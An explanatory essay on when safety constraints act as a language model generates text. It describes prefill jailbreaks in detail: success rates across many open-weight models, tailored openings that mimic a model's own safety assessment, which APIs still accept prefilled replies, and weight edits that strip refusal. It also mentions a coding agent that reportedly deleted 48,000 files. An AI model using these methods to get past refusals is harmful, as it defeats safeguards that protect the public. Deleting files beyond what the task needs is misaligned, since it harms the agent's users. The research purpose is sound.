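# Whether safety constraints are active at the moment a language model commits to an action

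## How a model chooses its next step, and what it means for a constraint to be active

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies turn these models into chat assistants by training them further to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons. This learned tendency to refuse is the most familiar kind of safety constraint. Some inputs, called jailbreaks, get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, yet researchers who examine the model's internal states often find that those states still represent the request as harmful. This raises the question of when, as the model produces a reply, the constraint affects the output.

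*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests it was given. When Kwon forced the model's reply to begin with a few words of agreement and let it continue from there, it refused only 3. This technique, called a prefill attack, doesn't change the request. A refusal rate can't show whether the constraint had stopped operating by the time the model produced the harmful words, or was still operating but was overridden.

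### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule then picks one. The chosen token joins the text, and the cycle repeats. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes one cycle as a causal chain from token history through model state, token scores, and token selection to the realized token. Scores and selection are worth separating because a rule that draws at random from the probabilities implied by the scores can still pick a low-scoring token.

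One computation of the scores is a forward pass. Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At every token position the model holds a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal computation, give the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

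hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works only on the position at hand. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into scores for the next token.

Attention in these models looks only backwards. Each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. It follows that the states at the prompt's positions do not depend on anything written afterwards. Kwon describes them as "bit-for-bit identical" with and without the forced words. So when a researcher finds that the internal reading of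 a request survives a prefill attack, that is no discovery; the architecture guarantees it. What later tokens can change is how strongly later positions draw on that reading. (Jailbreaks that reword the request are another matter, since they alter the input from which the reading comes.)

### The chat format and refusal training

The model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Software marks off each turn with formatting tokens. The ones that open the model's turn are called the assistant header, and the model computes the first word of its reply at the header's last token.

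Refusal training uses this format. Developers show the model harmful requests followed by refusals, or reward refusals over compliant answers, and adjust the weights until refusals score higher. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) observe in *Behavior Beyond Text* that most of this training and testing concerns text. That leaves open whether the habit of refusing carries over to actions.

In Shkolnikov's chain, a prefill attack intervenes at selection, replacing whatever the model would have selected with forced words. The state and scores at the end of the header are the same as in the plain run, and in Kwon's plain runs those scores led to a refusal every time. After the forced words, the output depends on the scores at later positions, where the agreement is already part of the token history. A constraint can therefore prevail in the scores at one position and have no effect at the next.

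### Two clocks

The moment at which a model commits to something can refer to a token position in the text or to a layer within the processing of a single token. A signal may come early in one sequence and late in the other.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write several lines before giving a yes-or-no verdict. At each token, they computed the log-probability of a "yes" ending minus that of a "no" ending. They count the model as committed from the first point where this difference favours the eventual answer by a set margin (about 88% to 12%) and does not flip afterwards. On average, that point came 17 to 31 tokens before a reader could tell the verdict from the text. The measure tracked the model's eventual answer, even when that answer was wrong.

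Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tracked information about harm and the push towards refusal across both the model's layers and the text it writes. Across the layers, information about harm was easiest to extract from what attention adds in the early layers, while the push towards refusal came mostly from MLPs in the late layers. Across the text, information about harm could still be extracted throughout the model's written reasoning, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only where the answer began. No single layer is the right one to check in every model, though. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and finds that they differ in whether refusal settles at the layer where it draws on information about harm, settles early, or remains reversible.

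The clocks also constrain each other. In the equation above, attention at layer ℓ reads what earlier positions held after layer ℓ−1. A signal that first arises at layer 20 of one position can therefore reach later positions only from layer 21 upwards, unless it gets into the text through the chosen token. A forced word, by contrast, enters as input to the first layer, so it can influence every layer.

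### The commitment point

The commitment point is the step after which the harmful continuation or action goes ahead unless something interrupts it. In prose this boundary is soft, because the model computes new scores at each token and can still refuse at any point after a harmful word. Commitment therefore depends on how likely a reversal still is, which researchers can estimate by sampling alternative continuations from successive points in the text. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses this method to locate the sentence in a model's reasoning at which it commits to a deception.

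A tool call is structured text that outside software executes, for example to send an email, run a command or place an order. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3 models without written reasoning. These models open a call by generating a special marker as their first token, so they choose between calling a tool and answering in words at that token. The marker does no harm by itself, and whether the call is harmful can depend on the function name and arguments that follow. For example, Gupta and colleagues count a patient-record query as a violation when the option for protected data is switched on. Until the call is complete, the model can in principle still write something harmless. After that, the software executes the call, and the model has no further token at which to reconsider before the effect occurs.

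How much this matters depends on the tool. Repeating a web search does little harm, but a wire transfer may be impossible to reverse. A bystander may also have little time to interrupt. The coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*).

A model's own later account is poor evidence of when it committed. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which the model must secretly pick a number from 1 to 10 and reply only that it has done so. If tokens are selected deterministically until the user asks for the number, and the answer is then sampled at random, every repetition of the game reaches that question in exactly the same internal state. Any differences between the answers therefore cannot come from numbers picked earlier.

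Written reasoning also does not always include a clear statement of the agent's decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) defines an agent's commitment as the earliest checked point in its reasoning after which its preferred action never changes. All 1,276 decisions in the study have such a point by construction, but only 753 contain a sentence that concludes in favor of the action taken and is not contradicted later. This point can be identified only in retrospect, and an intervention might still have changed the agent's preference after it.

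### Four conditions of a constraint

Suppose that, without the constraint's influence, the harmful continuation would score g higher than refusal at the commitment point, and that the constraint reduces this lead by c. The model then favours the harmful continuation whenever g − c is above zero. Real contributions interact and do not simply add, but treating them as additive makes the cases easier to distinguish. When g is positive, a constraint can be in one of four conditions.

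| Condition | Balance of scores | Harm information in the internal state | Effect of removing that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | c = 0 | none | none |
| Readable but unused | c = 0 | present | none |
| Causally used but outweighed | 0 < c < g | present | the harmful continuation gains a larger lead |
| Decisive | c > g | present | refusal turns into compliance |

"Readable" means a simple classifier can extract the information from the model's internal state, whether or not the model uses it. "Causally used" means removing or restoring the information changes what the model does. A constraint is active at the commitment point in the last two conditions, but it prevents harm only in the last. When g is negative, the model would not have gone ahead even without the constraint, for instance because it lacked the right tool, so the constraint did not prevent the action.

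Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model built on an alternative to the transformer, comes close to the readable-but-unused case. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a classifier reading the model's internal states separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Yet the model rarely refuses. Amplifying its refusal direction, along which the internal states for refused and accepted requests differ, never produced a refusal, even at strengths high enough to make the output incoherent.

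In Kwon's model, the constraint looks more like it was outweighed. With a weaker forced opening, the model refused 41 harmful requests and complied with 29, and the strength of the internal harm reading predicted which requests it refused, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72. Prompt length and a count of alarming words did not predict refusal. Kwon concludes that the opening "overpowered" the harm signal. A correlation across 70 requests is moderate evidence for this at best, and interventions are needed to show that the model uses the harm signal causally.

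### Telling the conditions apart

The classifier in these studies is a probe, usually a linear one. Researchers collect the model's internal states at one layer and position for hundreds of harmful and harmless requests, fit the probe to those states, and test it on other requests.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can accurately detect harmful requests even when the model's constraint against complying with them is not working. The researchers fitted probes on eight chat models, then applied the frozen probes to 138 versions of those models that had been trained further on ordinary data, such as general instructions and maths problems. The further training had markedly weakened refusal in 84 of the versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful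 from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

At the last token of the assistant header, however, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. So the information was intact at the request itself but clearly not decisive. A probe cannot show whether it was unused or outweighed, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

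Barez and colleagues describe several ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something that merely accompanies harm. Cao and colleagues found some evidence of this, since even in the original models the AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 on requests from sources the probes had never seen. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise, so careful studies train a second one on randomly assigned labels and report how much better the real one does. Most importantly, the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a simple probe misses.

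To test for use, researchers change the internal state in mid-computation and watch the output. There are three common operations:

- **Removal** deletes the part of the state h that lies along the probe's direction w, giving h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If behaviour changes, the model depended on something in that part.
- **Addition**, or steering, gives h + αv, where v is often the average state for one kind of request minus the average for another, and α sets the strength.
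- **Transplanting**, or activation patching, overwrites states in one run with states saved from a run on a different input, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it.

Gong and colleagues used transplanting and steering to study the choice to call a tool. They built pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb, such as "write" against "discuss", and kept those in which Qwen3-8B called a tool for the first verb and answered in words for the second. Transplanting a single state, at layer 24 of the last prompt position, from the "write" run into the "discuss" run produced a tool call in every held-out pair. Averaging the difference between the two states over 300 pairs gave a vector that switched calls on when added and off when subtracted. The signal was decisive in these pairs, though keeping only pairs in which the verb changed the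 model's choice makes it look stronger. In long customer-service conversations with many tools, the same vector induced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model had answered in words, and suppressed 36.7% of the calls it had made. A random vector of equal length induced calls at 0.0% of those points and suppressed 1.5% of the calls.

Without such controls, a striking result may mean very little. Kwon first transplanted the average state of harmful prompts into the start of the forced reply, and refusal returned to 100%. Transplanting the average state of harmless prompts also returned refusal to 100%. Any foreign state there interrupted the forced reply, so the experiment showed nothing specific to harm. Even in well-controlled work, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that a different metric or a different way of corrupting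 the input could lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

It is harder to show that a model doesn't use a piece of information than to show that it does, because models often carry the same information in several places, and when a researcher deletes one copy the others can make up for it. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which probes detected harm almost perfectly at every layer tested (AUC of at least 0.997), but removing the harm contrast at layer 8 had roughly one seventieth of the effect of removing it at layer 16. Taken alone, this suggests that the model doesn't use the information at layer 8. Removing the contrast from layers 8 to 15 together did shift the balance between refusing and answering, although layer 15 has a large effect by itself and may account for that shift.

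## What simultaneous and sequential checking each predict about robustness

The four conditions above describe a constraint at a single step. A reply has many steps, and how well a constraint withstands an attack depends on which of them it influences. There are three simple hypotheses:

- A start-only check acts before the harmful choice, typically on the first few words of the reply, and never again.
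- An every-step check acts on each choice as the model makes it.
- An after-only check acts once the harmful text or action is complete.

An every-step check is simultaneous because it influences the choice of a harmful continuation at the step where the model makes that choice. The other two checks are sequential because they operate only before or after that step. A real model may mix all three, but the pure versions predict different results in four situations: a forced opening, a disguised request, a long response and a single irrevocable tool call.

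### Predictions

If safety is checked only at the start, forcing the opening words of the answer bypasses the check, and nothing remains to stop the rest. Refusal should then fall to roughly the level of a model without safety training, and a longer forced opening should make little difference. If safety is checked at every step, the attacker bypasses only the checks on the forced words, and the model should often break off soon after them. If only the finished text is checked, the check should work equally well however the text began.

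A disguised request hides its purpose, so a check that runs only at the start happens when the harm is hardest to detect. The answer is usually plainer than the request, so a check at every step should produce late refusals, after the harmful content begins to appear. Information about harm does seem to accumulate as the model writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal states in harmless and harmful conversations. Right after the prompt, the two groups overlapped. Deeper into the answer they separated, but only when the researchers inserted a fresh assistant header and read the state there. At ordinary generated tokens, the overlap grew. This result shows only that the information can be read from the model's internal states, not that the model uses it to refuse.

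If the check runs only at the start, a longer answer is no safer, because a harmful answer that has begun will also finish. If the check runs at every step, each further token is another chance to stop. If it runs only after the answer is complete, the whole harmful text has already been written, and the outcome depends on whether anyone has seen it yet. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for separate guard models, which can be so slow that they flag an answer only after the user has received it.

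Some of these rankings reverse when the action is an irrevocable tool call. A start-only check may do well if the harm is visible when the turn begins, and it runs again every turn because each turn has its own header. An every-step check has only a few tokens in which to detect the harm, which may lie in one argument near the end. An after-only check comes too late unless the software holds the call until the check finishes, in which case the check happens before the commitment point.

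### Why training favours the start

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, describe the extreme case of a start-only check. Write x for a harmful request, h for a harmful answer and h₁ for its first token. The probability of the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer to zero by setting the probability of its first token to zero, even if the probability of the rest given that token stays at 1. The model then never gives the harmful answer unprompted, but anyone who supplies the first token gets the rest. Ordinary training does little to lower the second probability, because people don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts on a harmful answer and then refuses. A model that always opens with a refusal also hardly ever produces the harmful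 openings that reward-based training could penalise.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a proof of this. The training signal at token t depends on how much the choice of that token changes the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given the tokens so far. If the first k tokens settle whether the answer is harmful, the harm-reducing signal is exactly zero for every later token. Young calls k the harm horizon. Few real answers have such a sharp cut-off, but Young also shows that the signal shrinks as a token's influence on harm shrinks. The result covers training that scores a model's outputs, but not methods that train its internal states directly.

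Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Language models tend to continue whatever they have begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. Even before safety training, a model given the first few words of a refusal predicts the rest with confidence, so safety training on those later words teaches it little. Both arguments give reason to expect that a conventionally trained model checks safety only at the start of its response, but neither shows that any particular model does.

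### A toy model

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a start-only check refuses 99% of harmful requests, while an every-step check stops the response with probability 0.02 at each token, independently of the other tokens. If an attacker forces the first k tokens of an n-token answer, the every-step check lets the answer finish with probability 0.98ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The last row of the table also assumes that 30% of attacks disable every check at once.

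| Share of harmful outputs that finish | 200-token answer | Same answer, first 25 tokens forced | 20-token tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-only check | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Every-step check, independent failures | 1.8% | 2.9% | 67% |
| Every-step check, 30% of attacks silence it | 31% | 32% | 77% |

In the first column, the start-only check looks slightly better than the independent every-step check. A test that only counts refusals of plain requests would therefore rank the start-only check higher, even though it gives no protection once an attacker skips it. The forced opening barely weakens the every-step check, because 175 chances to stop remain.

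Many small chances to stop an output give less protection when the output is short, as with the tool call. To let only the same 1.8% of 20-token calls finish, the check would need about an 18% chance of stopping the call at each token, instead of 2%. Even for long answers, the share that finish understates the harm, because with a 2% chance of stopping at each token, about half of the answers run past 34 tokens, which may be enough to give away a password or a name.

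In *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) treat generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They assume that refusal is absorbing, meaning that a model that starts to refuse keeps refusing. The toy model likewise treats a stopped answer as stopped for good.

Young defines recoverability as a model having at least a minimum probability of producing a word that turns towards refusal, at every position up to some depth and after almost every harmful beginning in a specified set. If that minimum is 0.02 and such a word always ends the harmful answer, at most 1.8% of 200-token answers can finish.

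### When checks fail together

The 31% in the table combines the 30% of attacks that disable every check at once with the 1.8% of the remaining attacks that also succeed (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.018). Strengthening individual checks can reduce only the second term, so at least 30% of attacks succeed however many tokens the answer has. Repeated checks help only to the extent that they fail independently.

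*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about combining safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures are perfectly correlated.

Checks inside one model are unlikely to be independent, because they use the same weights and later positions draw on what earlier positions computed about the request. A disguise that makes the model misinterpret the request can weaken every check that relies on that interpretation. Forcing the opening of the response leaves the interpretation of the prompt intact, so a model that withstands forced openings may still fail against disguised requests.

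An average can hide correlation between the checks at different tokens. In the correlated version of the toy model, the average chance of stopping at the first token is 1.4%. A tester who measured this and assumed independence would expect 6% of the 200-token answers to finish, about a fifth of the share that actually do. Recoverability is harder to satisfy because it sets a minimum rather than an average. If the specified set includes beginnings that disable the check, the minimum is zero.

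Correlation can also make a steady check appear to fade. As answers get longer, a growing share of those still running come from the silenced group. After 100 tokens, the stopping rate among all the answers still running has dropped from 1.4% to about 0.5%, although no individual check has weakened. Forced openings avoid this distortion because the researcher can bring every request to the same depth, whether or not the model would have stopped earlier.

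### Being active at the right step is not enough

An every-step check in the toy model sometimes wins. A real constraint could be outweighed at every step.

*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a response over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It counts a refusal signal whenever a refusal word is the model's leading candidate for a position, even if a different word ends up there. Such signals were common in both safe and unsafe answers, so a lack of refusal candidates does not by itself explain the unsafe ones. The results suggest that safety depends more on when the signal appears and whether it lasts until the model finalizes its words than on whether it appears at all.

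Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that components within a single layer of Sarvam-30B pushed in opposite directions on refusal. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indian languages, which means it sends each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. For requests the model refused, the researchers estimated how much each component contributed to the score of a refusal word. In the final layer, the experts contributed +9.5 and attention −8.9, leaving a small net push towards refusal.

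Halving attention's contribution in that layer made the model refuse 54% of the tested harmful requests that it had previously answered, while it wrongly refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests. This suggests that in many of the failures, a push towards refusal was present at the right step but was outweighed. A defence that only moved the check to that step would not have helped in those cases, because the check was already there.

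### When an early check is enough

A constraint also need not act at every step. An early check can protect a whole response if something carries its verdict forward.

The opening words of a refusal can be enough to keep a model refusing. Qi and colleagues took base models, which have had no safety training, and forced their replies to begin with a short apology and refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. These models had no learned habit of refusing, so they were continuing the refusal they had been given, much as they would continue any other text.

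*ShallowDefend* (2026) builds a model that assesses the request in writing and then produces a token stating its decision before it answers. Its word probabilities differ from an unaligned model's throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision token, but hardly at all later in the response. In an ordinary chat model, so little difference in the later words would suggest that the answer was unprotected. Here, the later words need no separate check as long as they are consistent with the decision. The comparison cannot show how the model would behave if an attacker forced a false decision into the text.

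Inserted text can override a verdict that a model has already written. Lyu and colleagues found that forcing a harmful passage into the middle of a refusal usually redirected two chat models into a harmful answer. Refusal in these models is therefore not absorbing, meaning that they can begin to refuse and still go on to comply. The base models kept refusing because they tend to continue what has begun, and this tendency applies equally to the harmful passage.

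Internal signals may need renewing too. When Kompella and Mahajan added Sarvam-30B's harm signal at a middle layer during one forward pass, the score of a refusal word rose in the next few layers, but the gain had disappeared by the output. Adding the signal again at every generated token restored refusal in 65% of the harmful cases that the model had answered, compared with about 13% for a random signal of equal strength.

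A verdict stored outside the text is less vulnerable to words forced into the model's response. Kwon points out that a monitor reading the model's internal states at the prompt is immune by construction to forced openings, though not to reworded requests. Software can act on the monitor's verdict whatever the model goes on to write.

The verdict can still go out of date. In computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. In a passage quoted on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2005), they add that proposals to save time by remembering an earlier result should "be examined skeptically", and that systems must update remembered results when permissions change. An agent faces the same problem when it approves a task and then reads a file that changes what the task would do. One good early check may be enough for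 a short answer to a fixed question, but a long task needs a new check whenever new information could change the verdict.

### What would count against each hypothesis

Refusals that begin well after a forced opening would be evidence against a start-only check, provided that they are more frequent than in the same model before safety training, since a model without that training also breaks off sometimes. Young recommends measuring the chance of recovery at several positions, not just the refusal rate at the start. A change in later word probabilities after safety training would not be enough evidence. All positions share the same weights, so training on the first words can change later probabilities without making the model more likely to recover.

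If refusal collapses after a short forced opening and stays low, the model has no every-step check strong enough to protect the answer. It could still have a weaker check that is active but outweighed. To test for a weaker check, researchers have to remove the harm information at the later positions. If removing it has no effect, even across several layers at once, that is evidence against the every-step hypothesis.

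A check that runs only after the model acts doesn't explain ordinary refusals well, because they come before any harmful text. Such a check could still apply to particular actions, as when a model makes a tool call and then objects to it. An experiment would count against this possibility if removing harm information before the call made the call more frequent. An apology afterwards isn't evidence either way, because a model can write one whether or not the constraint influenced the call.

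## Prefill attacks: how refusal falls as the forced opening grows

In 2024, Qi and colleagues measured how much safety training had changed a model's predictions at each position in a harmful answer. They compared two small chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with their base models.

Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two probability distributions. At position k of a harmful answer y to a request x, both models receive the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. Each then gives a probability to every possible next token v. The divergence at that position is

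Dₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [ P_chat(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

The measure is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the chat model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. The comparison needs harmful answers, which a well-behaved model won't write, so Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark.

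In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. This fits how uniformly the refusals began. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

A low divergence later in the answer still doesn't rule out an every-step check. Suppose that safety training raises the chance of a refusal word from 5% to 99% at the first token and from 0.01% to 2% at each later token, and changes nothing else. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 2.9 at the first token and 0.09 at each later one. On a graph, the later tokens would look almost untouched. But a 2% chance of stopping at each token is the same as the every-step check in the toy model, where only 1.8% of 200-token answers finished.

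A forced opening tests for such a check more directly. Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first k tokens of a harmful answer, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge the output. With nothing forced, the model produced almost no harmful output. The share of harmful outputs was 42.1% with 5 forced tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the increase in harmful answers comes from the first five forced tokens, and an opening eight times as long adds only 15 percentage points. We would expect this pattern if the safety check happened only at the start of the response. It is harder to judge whether the model also ends up about as harmful as one without safety training. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but without a forced opening, so the comparison with 57.0% is rough. Some of the harmless outputs may also have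 been continuations too poor to count as harmful, rather than refusals.

In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers, with no forced opening, from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens' probabilities and a weak penalty on the rest, the rate rose only to 4.6%, so keeping the opening intact was enough to preserve most refusals. But this concentration of refusal in the first tokens results from training, and the same model largely withstood forced openings after it was trained to recover from them.

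### Fifty newer models

Llama-2 and Gemma are now old models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit institute FAR.AI, is the largest study of prefill attacks and covers 50 open-weight models from six providers. It used 179 harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each request, the researchers wrote five versions of each of 23 types of forced opening, which made 115 attempts per request. As a control, they also sent each request 115 times with no forced opening.

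Two other models graded the replies without being given the forced words. One rated how much the reply would help someone do harm, and the other labelled it harmful or harmless. An attempt counted as a success only if the reply got at least 80% of the top score and was also labelled harmful. The researchers found a few misjudged replies in a sample they inspected, and they did not check whether the harmful content was accurate.

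They report two success rates for each model. The first is the share of requests for which the most effective type of opening worked in at least one of its five versions. Among six large recent models, this rate was over 90% for four, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, 74% for GLM-4.7, and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The second is the share for which at least one of the 115 attempts worked. It was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

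The second rate is a better measure of an attacker's chances than of the constraint's strength. If a model had an independent 98% chance of resisting each attempt, 115 attempts would still succeed at least once for 90% of requests. In the control, which used no forced opening, repetition alone led DeepSeek-R1 to give a harmful reply at least once to 83% of the requests.

The spread between types of opening is more informative about timing. Averaged over the six models, a generic phrase of agreement worked for 19.6% of requests, a phrase of agreement that named the topic for 47.1%, and the most effective type for 73.7%. What the forced words say evidently matters too, because if the constraint acted only on the first few words, any fluent opening that wasn't a refusal should work about equally well. Some openings may push the model harder towards compliance, or a generic phrase may leave it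 at a point where a refusal is still a natural next sentence.

Struppek and colleagues also provide a rough version of the comparison that Qi's experiment lacked. They tested copies of three models after other developers had edited the weights to remove most of the refusal behaviour. With no forced opening, these copies gave harmful replies to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The original models gave harmful replies at about the same rates when attacked. However, the attacks had 115 attempts per request and the copies had only 5, so the similar rates overstate how strong the attacks are on a single try.

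### Openings forced into the reasoning

Many of the newer models are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Struppek and colleagues mostly placed the forced words at the start of this reasoning. When an attack succeeded on the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, GLM-4.7 or Kimi-K2-Thinking, the model typically wrote the harmful content almost entirely in its reasoning, and often then refused in its answer.

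The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks, which is reasonable because the reasoning already contained the harmful details and anyone running an open-weight model can read it. But the refusals show that a constraint could still determine the first words of the answer after failing throughout the reasoning. This fits Weng and colleagues' finding that the strong push towards refusal inside a model appeared only where the answer began.

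When the opening was forced into GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, even the full set of attempts succeeded for only 25% of requests. The model usually explained briefly why the request was disallowed and then refused. When the attack bypassed the reasoning and forced the opening of the answer instead, the success rate rose to at least 99%. The model's resistance therefore depended on generating its own assessment of the request before answering.

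Refusal also depended on the assessment being genuine. One tailored opening, which imitated the model's own assessments and falsely judged the request acceptable, worked for 92.2% of requests. Openings tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the attack's success rate from about 32% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the attack also cut the reasoning short. In these models, the later text follows the written verdict whether or not the model reached it.

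### From 25 tokens to thousands

Unlike Struppek and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues studied the length of the opening systematically, in the same work that tracked how information about harm builds up over an answer. They wanted forced openings of up to thousands of tokens, but strong models rarely write harmful text that long, so they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a GPT model to comply. It then answered every harmful request from four benchmarks, averaging more than 3,500 tokens per answer. They cut these answers off at different points to get openings of any length they needed.

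The model continued from the cut, and the researchers searched its next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. On AdvBench, one of the four benchmarks, a 25-token opening lowered the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10% in many models, including GPT-OSS. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused 0% to 1.3% of requests, depending on the benchmark.

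These figures imply a per-token chance of stopping, if we assume that chance is constant over the 50 tokens. The toy model's every-step check, at 2% per token, would produce a refusal within 50 tokens 64% of the time. A refusal rate of 10% corresponds to about 0.2% per token, at which 69% of 200-token answers with 25 forced tokens would still finish. Gemma's AdvBench figure at 500 tokens, 0.4%, corresponds to less than 0.01% per token. Any check these models apply in the middle of an answer is far too weak to protect it.

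Searching for phrases is a crude test for refusals. It misses a model that changes the subject without an explicit refusal or that refuses after 60 tokens, and it can count a harmful passage as a refusal if it contains "I cannot". The results also can't be compared directly with Qi's curve, which measures harmfulness, because a drop in refusals to 10% doesn't mean that 90% of the outputs were harmful.

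As the forced opening grows, its content also becomes more harmful. A 25-token opening may contain little beyond agreement and a restatement of the request, while a 500-token opening is well into the harmful details. Refusal falls even though the model has more evidence that the text is harmful, so a lack of such evidence is unlikely to explain the fall.

### Who can still write the opening

To carry out a prefill attack, an attacker must be able to write the opening of the model's reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can do this. With a hosted model, it depends on whether the provider's interface accepts prefilled replies, and some of the largest providers have recently stopped accepting them.

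Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "unique ability" and recommended it for uses such as enforcing an output format. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview now return an error when a request ends with a partly written reply. Google tells developers moving to two of its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models to remove "prefilled model turns" from their requests.

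OpenAI's position is less explicit. Its API reference page *Cancel a response* describes assistant messages as presumed to come from the model's earlier turns. In a thread on its developer forum, *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a participant replied that OpenAI will not allow a request to continue such a message, but that reply is not official documentation.

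Other companies still document the feature. Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* explains how developers can force the start of a reply. It recommends a safety-minded opening to defend against jailbreaks, and notes at the end that the same principle can get the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Huawei Cloud, whose service hosts open-weight models, also supports forced openings.

Rejecting these requests stops the attack at the interface without changing the model. It also prevents outside researchers from using the ordinary interface to repeat the Claude Sonnet 4 measurement on Anthropic's newer models. Low refusal after a forced opening is well documented for open-weight models and one older commercial model, but how the newest commercial models would behave is much less clear.

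### One curve, two explanations

The fall in refusal fits both a constraint that has switched off and one that the forced words outweigh. As before, g is the harmful continuation's lead without the constraint, and c is the amount by which the constraint reduces it. If the model samples between just two options, refusing and continuing, it refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e^(g − c)). Take a plain request with g = 2 and c = 5, which the model refuses 95% of the time. After a long forced opening, either of these hypothetical changes brings refusal down to 12%:

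| Constraint after the opening | g | c | Refusal | Refusal after removing the harm information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 2 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Present but outweighed | 7 | 5 | 12% | 0.1% |

The number of refusals would drop by the same amount in both rows. The whole curve could match too, if each added token reduces c in one case by as much as it increases g in the other.

In some tests, the forced words clearly did not remove the model's ability to refuse. Zhang and colleagues restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% by inserting a fresh assistant header in the middle of the answer, and several reasoning models refused as soon as their answer began. But models learn to refuse at headers and at the start of answers, so a recovery there doesn't show whether the constraint was influencing the tokens before it. Differences between types of opening don't settle this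 either, because a more effective opening could be increasing g or reducing c further.

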